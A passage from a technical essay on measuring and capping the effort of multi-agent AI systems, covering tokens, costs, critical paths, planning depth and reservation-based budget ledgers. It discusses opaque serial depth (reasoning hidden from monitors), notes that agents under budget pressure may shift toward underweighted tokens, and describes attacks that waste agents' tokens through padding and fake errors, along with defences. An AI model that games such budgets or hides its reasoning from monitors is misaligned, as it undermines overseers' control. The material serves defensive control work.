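Multiplying the second total by $4 per million gives the earlier figure of $16.60, and multiplying the third by 98 billion operations per token gives the compute estimate.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the operator switches the eight workers to a model with a tenth as many active parameters, and the workers then need three times as many tokens of every class. The run's raw total rises from 3.18 million to 8.94 million tokens, while the basic estimate of operations falls by nearly two thirds. Whether effort has gone up or down depends on the operator's purpose in measuring it. With a single index, the choice of weights would determine the answer in advance, and most readers of the index would never see those weights.

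It is better to report separate totals for calls, tokens by class and model, money spent at the day's prices, processor and GPU hours, and requests to outside services. Estimated operations can be included with a note of the assumed model size. These totals overlap, since part of the money pays for the tokens, so they shouldn't be added together.

A weighted sum is defensible when its purpose determines the weights. Prices are the right weights for a budget in dollars, because the company pays them. A limit on effort may also need a single number, so that a program can check whether the next call may start. In that case, the operator should fix the weights before the run and set separate limits on anything the sum leaves out.

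*Agent in a Bottle* largely does this. Each run had a budget of 5 million weighted tokens and a separate ten-hour limit, so an agent that moved its work to the GPU still had to finish in time. The agents could check how much of each budget remained. All ten models ran in the same software under the same formula, which made the comparison reasonably fair.

The budget did not equalize cost or compute. Average spending per run ranged from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Claude Opus 5. Part of the gap arose because some agents stopped early, and one Flash-Lite run ended with nearly 4.95 million weighted tokens unused. Most of the rest is presumably due to differences in the models' prices.

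Even with one model, the same weighted total can correspond to different costs. At the illustrative prices, 5 million weighted tokens could be $20 of uncached input or $50 of output, because output costs five times as much as input but is weighted only twice as heavily. A system under pressure to stay within such a budget could shift towards whichever kinds of token are underweighted. An operator can see that shift and recalculate earlier runs with better weights only if the log contains the separate counts, not just the weighted total.

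## Measuring elapsed time, parallel work and planning depth

Elapsed time is part of effort too, but it doesn't add up the way tokens do, because calls can overlap. Two one-minute calls take two minutes in sequence but only one in parallel. An operator therefore needs several measures of time, and also needs to measure how far ahead the system plans.

### Three figures for time

Total call time is the sum of all call durations. The contract comparison makes 106 calls of one minute each, so its total call time is 106 minutes. The critical path is the longest chain of calls in which each call had to wait for the one before it. Here it consists of the orchestrator's 5 planning calls, any one worker's 12 calls and the 5 merging calls, for a total of 22 minutes. Elapsed time is the clock time from the root request to the last call it caused, including any waiting.

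To find the critical path, an operator needs to know which earlier calls each call depended on. A program can then go through the calls in order and compute for each one:

earliest finish = its own duration + the latest of the earliest finishes among the calls it depended on

The largest result is the length of the critical path.

Parent identifiers don't show these dependencies. All 12 of worker 3's calls have the same parent, so the tree looks the same whether they had to run in sequence or could have started together. Start and end times can also mislead. If the company's account allows only one call at a time, all 106 calls run one after another, and a program that relies on timing will report a critical path of 106 minutes. Recording which earlier outputs went into each prompt is more reliable.

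### How much parallel work can shorten a run

Suppose that at most *p* calls can run at once, so the system has *p* slots. The run can't be shorter than its critical path. It also can't be shorter than the total call time divided by *p*, because *p* slots can complete only *p* minutes of calls per minute. In the 1960s and 1970s, the mathematicians Ronald Graham and Richard Brent derived upper bounds for parallel work. For greedy scheduling, which never leaves a slot free while a call is ready to start, the two bounds are:

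max(total / *p*, path) ≤ elapsed time ≤ (total − path) / *p* + path

The upper bound holds because every ready call is already running whenever a slot is free, so each such minute shortens the longest remaining chain by a minute. The contract comparison can therefore have at most 22 minutes with a free slot. If it has all 22, it completes at least 22 minutes of call time in them, which leaves at most 84 for the minutes when all eight slots are busy. Those 84 take 10.5 minutes, so the run takes at most 32.5 minutes. Fewer minutes with a free slot would lower this maximum.

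| Slots | Lower bound (minutes) | Upper bound (minutes) | Contract comparison (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 53 | 64 | 58 to 64 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 43 | 34 to 43 |
| 8 | 22 | 32.5 | 22 |

With four slots, the order of the work affects the elapsed time. If four workers run to completion and then the other four do the same, the workers take 24 minutes and the whole run takes 34. If the scheduler instead shares the slots among seven workers and leaves the eighth until last, the seven take 21 minutes and the eighth takes another 12 while three slots are idle, so the whole run takes 43 minutes.

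With eight slots, each worker has its own, so the run always takes 22 minutes. The upper bound of 32.5 minutes also covers systems that have the same total and path but arrange their calls differently. For example, 84 independent calls and a separate chain of 22 calls could take 32 minutes if the chain started last.

These bounds assume that calls wait only for one another or for a slot, and that the number of calls running doesn't affect how long each one takes. They help find delays even when the assumptions fail. If the comparison takes 50 minutes with eight slots, at least 17.5 of those minutes must be due to something else, such as a slow tool, a rate limit or poor scheduling.

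### Why a clock limit alone is weak

Suppose the operator stops every comparison after 30 minutes. With 80 contracts and enough slots for 80 workers, the run uses about nine times as many tokens as it does with eight contracts. Its critical path is still 22 minutes, so it finishes within the limit.

The limit restricts selection just as poorly. A system that drafts 8,192 reports in parallel and keeps the best achieves 13 bits of selection, compared with 3 bits for eight reports, but the drafting takes no longer.

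Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Time, Within Budget*, study systems that must finish a set of dependent subtasks by a deadline and within a budget. In their model, the costs of parallel attempts add up, while the time for each round of work depends only on the slowest subtask. If one attempt at a subtask succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 94% of the time. The eight attempts cost eight times as much but, with ideal parallelism, take about as long as one. A system with a deadline but no budget therefore has good reason to make as many attempts as it can. Wang and colleagues count a run as successful only if it meets both limits, for example by polishing a research paper within eight hours for at most $100.

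A clock limit does bound effort if the operator also limits how many calls can run at once:

total call time ≤ slots × elapsed time

Eight slots and 30 minutes allow at most 240 minutes of call time, or 7.2 million tokens at the example's rate of 30,000 tokens per minute. All calls under the root request have to share the eight slots, because giving each worker its own eight would leave the total without a limit. Switching to a faster model raises the token limit even if no setting changes.

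### Counting critical steps

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, uses a version of the critical path that counts steps instead of minutes. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of workers that run in parallel.

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running worker)

If each call is one step, the contract comparison has 22 critical steps. Moonshot limited critical steps rather than total steps in training and evaluation, to encourage the model to divide work among parallel workers. On WideSearch, a test of gathering information from many sources, the resulting system reached given scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not published enough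 detail for others to reproduce the training method.

Critical steps can reasonably replace the critical path when steps take about the same time and the orchestrator waits for the whole group to finish. They can mislead when step times vary. A worker that takes 5 four-minute steps delays the run by 20 minutes, but a worker with 12 one-minute steps is longer by step count. The formula also has no term for workers that start other workers. The longest-path calculation handles both cases.

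A limit on critical steps, like a limit on elapsed time, does not restrict how many workers run in parallel. Eighty workers taking 12 steps each in parallel add no more to the count than one worker taking 12 steps. Moonshot identified a related problem in training, which it calls "spurious parallelism", where an orchestrator starts many workers without dividing the task meaningfully. To discourage this, Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for completed subtasks and phased out the reward during training.

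*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports critical steps, total tokens and a speedup ratio, which is total steps divided by critical steps. Wu and colleagues count tool calls as steps and leave out a worker's final report. If we count AI calls instead, the contract comparison has a ratio of 106/22, or 4.8. The systems Wu and colleagues tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, had ratios between 1.35 and 1.71, so most of their work was sequential.

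A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a faster system. When Wu and colleagues gave only the main agent further training, the ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.42. But the critical path also grew, from 403 to 422 steps per question, and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.4%. They point out that redundant workers can inflate the ratio, and that it leaves out slow tools, communication and competition for shared resources.

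Another of their comparisons is relevant to whether effort can be used as a measure of optimization. Their full training method raised one model's accuracy from 58.0% to 73.5%, while tokens per question barely changed, from 331,000 to 337,000, and critical steps fell slightly, from 251 to 244. Someone who monitored only tokens and time would have missed the improvement.

### Separating work from waiting

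A run can take a long time because it does a lot of work or because it waits for a busy provider. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, an AI model-testing framework that can limit both clock time and working time. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines working time as clock time minus time spent waiting, for example in a queue for a model connection, to retry a request that the provider refused because of a rate limit, or for a person to approve an action.

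When parts of a test overlap, Inspect makes an exception and generally counts time as working time while any part is running a model request, a tool or a command, even if another part is waiting. The same delay can therefore count or not, depending on what the other parts are doing.

Suppose worker 3 in the contract comparison makes two calls, hits a rate limit and waits nine minutes. The other seven keep working, and worker 3 then makes its remaining ten calls. Elapsed time rises from 22 minutes to 31. Because at least one worker is busy throughout, working time is also 31 minutes. If all eight workers had waited during the same nine minutes, elapsed time would again be 31 minutes, but working time would be 22. Total call time is 106 minutes in both cases.

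So working time never adds up the work of parallel components, and it can't exceed clock time. It can also be too low, because UK AISI warns that Inspect doesn't count some work done during a wait, including background processes and commands that an agent runs on its own inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. A test can therefore run much longer than its working limit. AISI advises always setting a clock limit too, for example ten minutes of working time with a maximum of 30 minutes by the clock.

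An operator's meter can separate waiting from call duration by storing three times for each call: when the component asked for it, when the gateway sent it to the provider, and when the response arrived. The first interval is waiting and the second is the call's duration. If the gateway stores only the first and last times, worker 3's nine-minute delay is counted as model use, and total call time rises to 115 minutes. Failed attempts need their own times, since the provider may refuse one request at once and run another for five minutes before it fails.

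### Four figures for planning depth

Planning depth is how far ahead a plan's dependent steps reach. None of these times measures it, and it has no single accepted measure. Four figures are useful, although each can be large when there is little planning and small when there is a lot.

The length of the dependency chain is the number of calls on the longest chain, which is 22 in the contract comparison. A program can find it the same way it finds the critical path, counting each call as one. But a system that checks a delivery page 500 times, passing each result to the next check, has a chain of 500 calls and hardly any plan, while a single call may use thousands of reasoning tokens to work out a long plan. Developers can also shorten a chain just by merging calls. It helps to count the output tokens along the chain too. If the 580,000 output tokens in the contract comparison are spread evenly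 across its calls, the 22 calls on the longest chain produce about 120,000 of them.

The number of delegation levels is how many times one component starts another between the root request and the deepest worker. An operator can count them by following parent identifiers through the trace and including only the spans in which one component starts another. The contract comparison has one level. The count misses work that agents pass on in messages or files. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, parent identifiers would presumably have shown no delegation among the agents, because OpenAI had started them separately. The count can also be too high, because some software wraps every tool in its own agent, which adds a level without adding any planning.

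The text of the calls shows the period a stated plan covers. If the orchestrator writes a plan to compare the contracts today and ask for new prices in six months, the period is six months. Finding it requires a log of prompts and responses and a person or model to read them. The system may never carry out the plan, or it may act for months without writing one down. A report that recommends a ten-year purchasing strategy covers ten years of the company's actions, not the system's. Scheduler entries are better evidence because they make the system act again on a later date.

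Measuring the time between the first and last causally linked actions requires links between traces as well as within them. For a single contract comparison, this time is 22 minutes. It can be long even when a system does very little, such as setting a reminder that goes off a year later. A shared folder can make the measured time far too long by linking unrelated runs. While a process is still running, the measured time is only a minimum.

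### A weekly job that reads its own notes

Suppose the company runs the contract comparison every Monday. Each run starts by reading the previous run's notes and ends by saving new ones. Every run takes 22 minutes and looks the same as any other. The 52nd run starts 51 weeks after the first. The table compares this job with one on the same schedule that keeps no notes.

| Figure | One run | 52 runs with notes | 52 runs without notes |
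|---|---|---|---|
| Total call time | 106 minutes | 92 hours | 92 hours |
| Longest dependency chain | 22 calls | 1,144 calls | 22 calls |
| Levels of delegation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First to last action, linked by schedule | 22 minutes | 51 weeks | 51 weeks |
| First to last action, linked by notes | 22 minutes | 51 weeks | 22 minutes |

A 30-minute clock limit would never stop either job, since the system is active for only about 0.2% of the 51 weeks. The scheduler's links don't distinguish the jobs either, because all 52 runs descend from the request that created the schedule. Finding the chain of 1,144 calls requires a record of which notes each run read. If the run in week 20 fails to load its notes and starts over, the longest chain falls to 726 calls over 32 weeks.

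The chain shows that earlier runs could have influenced later ones, but the influence may be trivial. If the notes contain only the preferred layout of the report, the job is effectively 52 short tasks. If one run notes that a supplier refused a discount and that a later run should ask again in March, the runs are carrying out a plan that lasts longer than any one of them. The operator can check by reading the notes, or by repeating some runs with blank notes and comparing the results. Each of those runs needs several repeats, because a model's output varies even when its input is the same.

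The fourth figure, the period a stated plan covers, isn't in the table because it depends on what the notes contain. In the supplier example, it would be the time until March, even if the job continued all year.

### Serial depth inside a model

Some AI safety researchers study a different kind of depth, within the model. Most current language models can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before they write the next token. To reason for longer, they must write out intermediate steps, which people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without such a readable step. They count the simple operations that must follow one another even when unlimited operations can run in parallel, which is in effect a critical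 path for the model's arithmetic. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds from 4,490 operations for a model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for one with 27 billion.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule for which steps count as readable. The model must have learned to produce them from material that people can understand, such as text or code. Its developers must not have added outputs without such a meaning, or changed the model so that it treats its text as some other kind of data. For standard models, they give this approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

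depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

The context length is the number of tokens the model can draw on. With a context of 30,000 tokens, the model from the previous section, which has 60 layers and a width of 8,192, would have a depth of about 5,040. The depth is the same for one call, the 22-call chain and all 52 weekly runs, because readable text separates each call from the next. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that saving memories as text, summarizing earlier text and exchanging written messages with other agents do not increase the depth.

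Opaque serial depth therefore can't replace measuring the length of a call chain. It indicates how much sequential reasoning could happen where nobody can read it, and developers can calculate it from a model's design before any run.

Suppose the weekly job saved its notes not as text but as the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and each run updated them in one pass through the model. After 52 runs, the depth could reach about 262,000. By comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that model size and context length don't limit the depth of a system with this kind of memory, because each run can build on the last. An operator should therefore record the format of a system's memory and which runs read it.

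A low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable even if ordinary training garbles it. They chose this rule so that developers could apply it before training a model, and they recommend measuring separately how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

### Time horizons measure capability

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. It describes what a model can do rather than what a system did in a particular run, so it doesn't measure how deeply the system planned in that run.

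The system may take 22 minutes to do a contract comparison that takes a lawyer two days, so a short running time doesn't mean that the model can handle only short tasks. A model that is reliable only on tasks that take people ten minutes could still run the weekly job for a year, because a scheduler starts each run and the notes carry information forward. To estimate a time horizon, an operator would need to know how long people take on a range of tasks and how often the model succeeds at them, and a trace normally contains neither.

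## Enforcing one limit across concurrent calls

Enforcing a token limit is harder than adding up a run's tokens afterward, because the system has to decide whether a call may start before anyone knows how many tokens it will use. The input length is fairly predictable, but the output length depends on what the model writes. Providers normally report a call's full usage only when the call ends (Ye and Tan, 2026, *Agent Contracts*). A program that acts on reported usage can therefore block later calls, but it can't stop a single large call from exceeding the limit.

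### How eight correct checks break a limit

Suppose the contract comparison has 100,000 tokens left when all eight workers are ready for their next call. Each worker checks the shared total before any of these calls has finished, so all eight read 100,000 and start a 30,000-token call. Together the calls use 240,000 tokens, so the overshoot (the amount used beyond the limit) is 140,000 tokens.

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on the order of events. It happens because time passes between checking the total and adding to it, and for a model call this can be a minute or more.

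The worst case is easy to work out. Let *n* workers each make one call at a time, and let *m* be the most that a call can cost. Consider the last call to pass the check. At that moment, the recorded spending plus this call still fits within the limit. The only spending missing from the record belongs to calls that are still running. There are at most *n* − 1 of those, each costing at most *m*, and no further call starts. Therefore:

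worst-case overshoot = (*n* − 1) × *m*

Eight workers making 30,000-token calls can overshoot the limit by 210,000 tokens if exactly 30,000 remain when all eight check. If the program checks only that some budget is left, and not whether the next call fits, the overshoot can reach almost *n* × *m*, and even a single worker can overshoot by nearly a whole call.

An operator could accept the race and set the limit 210,000 tokens lower. That works while the number of workers is fixed, but a run with 80 workers would need a margin of 2.37 million tokens. Allowing only one call at a time removes the race, but the run then takes 106 minutes instead of 22.

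### Reservation and settlement

Hotels have a similar problem with guests who might empty the minibar. They place a hold on the guest's card for the most the stay is likely to cost, and replace it with the actual bill at the end. A gateway can do the same for each call:

1. Estimate the call's maximum cost, which is the input tokens plus the largest output the call may produce.
2. Check that this maximum fits in the free budget and subtract it, in one indivisible operation. No other worker's check can come between the two.
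3. Send the call, with the output cap used in the estimate.
4. When the response arrives, record the actual cost and return the rest of the reservation to the free budget.
5. If no response arrives, expire the reservation after a set time.

Here is the same situation with reservations of 30,000 tokens and calls that turn out to use 22,000 each.

| Moment | Free | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
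| Eight workers ready | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Three workers reserve | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Their calls finish | 34,000 | 0 | 66,000 |
| A fourth worker reserves | 4,000 | 30,000 | 66,000 |
| Its call finishes | 12,000 | 0 | 88,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000, and no order of events can push token use above that. The indivisible step takes milliseconds, so the calls still run in parallel. The last 12,000 tokens go unused because another call might need 30,000. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for connecting agents, uses more of the remainder by capping the next response's output at the number of tokens left, but the answer may then be cut off partway through.

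*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under resource limits, distinguishes this kind of reservation from a preflight check. A preflight check is useful for rejecting oversized calls early, but it sets nothing aside, so concurrent calls can each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

### When a worker disappears

A worker that crashes in the middle of a call leaves its reservation behind, and those 30,000 tokens stay locked for the rest of the run unless the reservation expires. A timeout can return them to the free budget, but the worker may only have been slow. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that declares a worker dead and refunds its allowance, after which the worker finishes late. If a replacement has used the refund by then, the system has used the same 30,000 tokens twice.

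How to handle an expired reservation depends on whether its call was sent. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. In that case, expiry moves the tokens from reserved to spent, and the operator can correct the figure once the provider's records are available. The gateway should also refuse to send a call under an expired reservation, so that a worker that resumes late has to request a new one. Giving each reservation its own identifier prevents a repeated settlement message from returning the same tokens twice.

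The same rule also works for limits on actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* gives the example of an agent that may make at most 20 changes to a company's live systems. If the confirmation of a change gets lost, the change may still have happened, so it should count towards the limit.

### Testing the race

Khan reproduced the race with three workers sharing a budget. Each worker made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, and Khan ran each version of the program 30 times. The amounts below are in units of a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units in every version except the last, and the programs estimated its cost at 31 units beforehand.

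| Version | Limit | Workers admitted | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

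A lock lets only one worker at a time check and change the counter. Khan tried three disciplined designs, one of them at two limits, and all three stayed within the budget every time. The thirty runs aren't thirty independent observations, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time. He presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism. The last version spent so little because it also used a much shorter prompt.

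Khan repeated the test with different limits and found that the unprotected program overshot only when three calls together used more than the limit. Someone who tests such a program with a high limit will therefore not see the overshoot.

Khan's Rust library prevents a program from copying a budget or using it again after handing it on. Three attempts to write the unprotected version with it failed to compile. The advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock, but the limit is no tighter than with a correctly locked counter. This protection also works only within a single running program. For workers on several machines, Khan sketches a shared reservation service and leaves its evaluation to future work.

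### How much to reserve

The guarantee depends entirely on the estimate in step 1. Khan's default estimator adds the longest permitted output to a byte-based estimate of the input. He says it reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the mean. An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer reduced the reservation to 1.0–1.1 times the cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

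Over-reserving makes part of the limit unusable, although it doesn't raise the bill when customers pay after use. Suppose the gateway reserves 150,000 tokens for each 30,000-token call in the contract comparison. Before the last merging call, the run has used 3.15 million tokens, so it needs a limit of at least 3.3 million to finish, although it uses only 3.18 million in total. Keeping all eight workers busy in their final round requires a higher limit. The run has used 2.79 million tokens by then, and eight reservations add 1.2 million, so some workers have to wait if the limit is below 3.99 million.

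Khan saw the effect in a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for building agents. With a five-cent limit, his program completed 22 of 40 tasks and rejected the other 18, though it had spent only 4.04 cents. Reservations averaged 5.6 times the cost of a call, or about one cent, so the remaining 0.96 cents was too little to reserve for another call.

Hidden reasoning tokens can break the guarantee. The estimate assumes that the provider never bills for more output than the request's cap allows. Khan warns that this fails for reasoning models when the cap doesn't cover their hidden tokens, which can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. Some providers offer a separate control on reasoning, which the operator can set and include in the reservation. On calls with extended reasoning, Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost, so few such calls fit under a limit at once. He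 recommends using the provider's control as the main limit for these models and reservations as a second layer.

Settlement also depends on the provider reporting usage truthfully. If the provider underreports, the gateway refunds tokens that the call actually used. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported half the true cost, and 666 of them exceeded the limit. When the provider reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138% of the limit. Checking the true bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the limit to 593 and the average overrun to 23%. An operator who distrusts the reports can also treat each reservation as fully spent, which restores the guarantee but wastes much of the budget.

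### One counter or many shares

A gateway can hold one counter for the whole run, or the orchestrator can divide the limit among the workers. Workers with their own shares don't compete for budget, and a worker stuck in a loop can use up only its own share.

The drawback is that part of the budget can go unused even when a worker needs it. Suppose the limit for the contract comparison is 4 million tokens, of which the orchestrator keeps 400,000 and gives each worker 450,000. If one contract is unusually long and needs 600,000, its worker stops early, although the other seven finish with 630,000 tokens left between them. With one shared counter, the whole run would have finished using 3.42 million. Khan's test had the same problem on a small scale. Dividing 60 units into three shares left every worker with too little for a single call, while the locked counter allowed one call.

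A single counter grants calls in the order they are requested, so some agents can get more than others. In another part of the Rig trial, four agents sharing one budget completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The gateway also can't safely admit any call while the counter is unavailable.

When shares pass down through several levels, the total stays within the limit if every component follows one rule. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that a component's own usage plus the budgets it gives its workers never exceed the component's budget. A worker that starts no others therefore uses at most its share. A parent whose workers all stay within their shares also stays within its own, and the same argument applies at each level up to the root. If the developer knows the tree in advance, a program can check the rule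 before the first call.

When a parent gives a worker a share of its budget, that share must be subtracted from the parent's. *Concordat* does this, and doesn't let a worker have an unlimited budget for anything that is limited for its parent. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative shares, so an orchestrator could give a worker −50,000 tokens and gain 50,000 itself. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

The two approaches work well together. *Agent libOS* applies each charge to the component that incurred it and to every component above it. The gateway can also check a call against both the worker's ceiling and the run's total in one indivisible step. The workers' ceilings can then add up to more than the run's limit. Eight workers with ceilings of 700,000 tokens each could together use 5.6 million, but the run's counter would still stop them at 4 million, and the worker with the long contract could finish.

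### Agent Contracts and the agent that used 56,000 tokens

Ye and Tan's framework gives each agent a contract that specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time, success criteria and stopping conditions. The contract combines a soft limit, which the model is only told about, with a hard limit, which an outside monitor enforces.

An orchestrator can issue subcontracts to workers as long as the subcontracts' budgets total no more than its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. They suggest dividing the budget equally, in proportion to expected difficulty, or by negotiation, and holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and surprises. When a worker finishes, its unused budget returns to a shared pool that other workers can draw on.

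Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report, with budgets adding up to at most 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of the conservation law in the 50 trials. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

Both statements can be true because the experiment checked conservation when the orchestrator handed out the budgets, not as the agents spent them. If the three budgets add up to 100,000, they still do after one agent has overspent. The monitor checks usage after each action, so an agent with a little budget left can start a call that takes it well past its limit.

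Elsewhere in the paper, Ye and Tan say that the agents together must not use more than the total, which makes the law about consumption. The overspending agent could have caused a violation of that version. The other two agents could have had 60,000 tokens between them. If they had used more than 44,000, the trial would have exceeded 100,000, and if they had used all 60,000, it would have reached 116,000. An operator who reads "zero violations" therefore needs to know whether it refers to budgets or to spending.

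The trials also provide little evidence about race conditions, since the three agents worked one after another. The released software can refuse a call before sending it, rather than stopping the agent afterwards. Khan compared it with his own library and a locked counter, and all three admitted one call and refused the next before sending it.

### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds reservations into a defence against attacks that waste an agent's tokens. An attacker might plant a huge block of text in a web page, or return fake errors so that the agent keeps retrying. A trusted program called the Host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a budget only once, so a subtask doesn't get a new budget if it is restarted or renamed.

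All calls go through a gateway in four stages. It reserves the maximum cost, sends the call, settles the actual cost, and verifies the result before releasing it to the agent. If the outcome of a call is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the gateway doesn't send the call again. At every moment the ledger satisfies this equation:

limit = spent + reserved + free in subtask budgets + free in the main pool + free in the recovery pool

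The budgets allow for the gap between reserved and actual cost. Chen and colleagues set them using data from a set of normal runs. At each call in a completed subtask, they added the call's full reservation to the subtask's spending so far, and they recorded the largest total for each subtask. This calculation assumes that the calls within a subtask run one after another. If a call costs more than its reservation, the gateway stops the run and records a fault, because the guarantee no longer holds.

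The recovery pool is 10% of the limit. An interrupted subtask can draw on it, but a run gets at most three attempts, and nothing refills the pool. Otherwise an attacker could cause failures to get more budget.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The comparison system had the same subtasks but none of the new budgets or checks. Without attacks, both systems succeeded on 76% of tasks with one model, and the rates were 86% against 83% with another. Token use changed by less than 2%. Results were less uniform for the strongest version of each attack, with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash.

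| Attack | Tokens per task, comparison system | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four fake timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Three points is only about four of the 127 tasks, but a drop of 14 points is harder to dismiss. The experiment compared the full design with a version that had almost none of it, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from reservations rather than from other parts, such as the shorter history that each subtask passes to the next.

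The recovery pool raised success rates, averaged over all attack strengths, from 21–31% to 55–64%, even though the system used less than 40% of the pool.

### When the total is final

Because work can continue after the answer arrives, the meter needs a way to detect when the total is final. Checking workers one at a time to see whether they have finished isn't reliable. Suppose a monitor checks worker 3 and finds it idle. Worker 5 then sends worker 3 another task and finishes. The monitor checks worker 5 and finds it idle too. Both results were correct at the time of the check, but worker 3 is about to make more calls.

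Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved the general problem of recording the state of a system whose parts share no clock. Their method uses a special message called a marker, and assumes that messages between any two components arrive in the order they were sent. *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008) sets out the rules:

1. Any component can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels.
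2. A component that receives its first marker records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
3. It then records whatever arrives on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives there too. Those messages were in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every component has received a marker on every incoming channel.

The components record their states at different times, but *Distributed Systems* (Leue, 2001) explains that the messages recorded in the channels account for the difference. In the example, the snapshot would show the extra task in transit or one of the two workers still busy.

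A snapshot is slightly out of date by the time it is complete. This doesn't matter for what Chandy and Lamport call stable properties, such as termination, which stay true once they become true. If the snapshot shows that every component was idle and no task was in transit, nothing inside the system can start work again, so the total is final. Otherwise, the monitor has to take another snapshot later.

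A system with a central gateway rarely needs markers. It can count the open tasks for each root request, adding one before a task enters the queue and subtracting one when the task is done. A component must register any new task before it reports its own as finished, or the count could reach zero too early. Tasks waiting for a timer also count as open.

Shares of a budget can serve the same purpose. Suppose the orchestrator's limit was 4 million tokens, and the components have reported spending 3.18 million and returned 820,000 unspent. These add up to 4 million, so no component has any budget left to start another call. If a share is still queued with its task, the sum is less than 4 million. The provider's bill may still lead to small corrections.

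### What to do at the limit

The least disruptive response is to refuse new calls and let the running ones finish, which engineers call draining. Draining can exceed the limit by as much as (*n* − 1) × *m*, unless the system uses reservations, in which case the ledger already includes the most those calls can use.

Cancelling the running calls is faster but often saves little, because the provider may charge for whatever the model has already written. The final token count may also never arrive, so the gateway should keep the full reservation until it can check the bill. Cancelling may therefore not free any budget immediately. It makes most sense when a call is doing harm or is clearly stuck.

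Stopping between two calls can also leave an action half done. Suppose the product also writes its findings to the company's contract database, one supplier at a time. If it stops after five of the eight suppliers, the database will contain a mix of old and new terms, and there may be no record of which are which. An agent might email a supplier and stop before recording the email, and the next run will then send it again.

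After an interruption, Chen and colleagues have the Host check what happened. It may retry an operation that it can confirm never ran, but it doesn't repeat one that succeeded or whose outcome it can't establish. Where possible, preventing an interruption takes less work than recovering from one. Before an agent starts a set of changes that belong together, the gateway can reserve enough of the limit for all of them, including the calls that record the result. If too little remains, the agent shouldn't start.

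The same applies to the end of a run. With a limit of 3.1 million tokens, and if each call reserved exactly the tokens it used, the contract comparison would have completed all its workers' calls but only two of the five merging calls. The company would have paid for nearly the whole run and received no report. If the orchestrator had set aside 150,000 tokens for merging at the start, the workers would have completed 93 of their 96 calls, and the lawyer would have received a report that had a few gaps and could list them.

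The last option is to hand the decision to a person, or to a component with authority over the budget. The system saves its progress, reports what remains, and waits. In *Concordat*, the model can request a step that needs approval, but only an approver supplied by the application can grant it. A request for more budget could work the same way. Any extra allowance should go on the same root request's ledger, because a new request would start counting from zero.

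## How cost caps work and fail in practice

An operator who doesn't build a ledger with reservations can still use the caps that model providers and agent software offer. These caps count different things, and many cover only part of a composite system.

### Limits on output and turns

The narrowest cap limits how much a model may write in one response. The provider applies it while the model is writing, so it works immediately and the customer's code can't bypass it. It doesn't limit the input or the number of calls.

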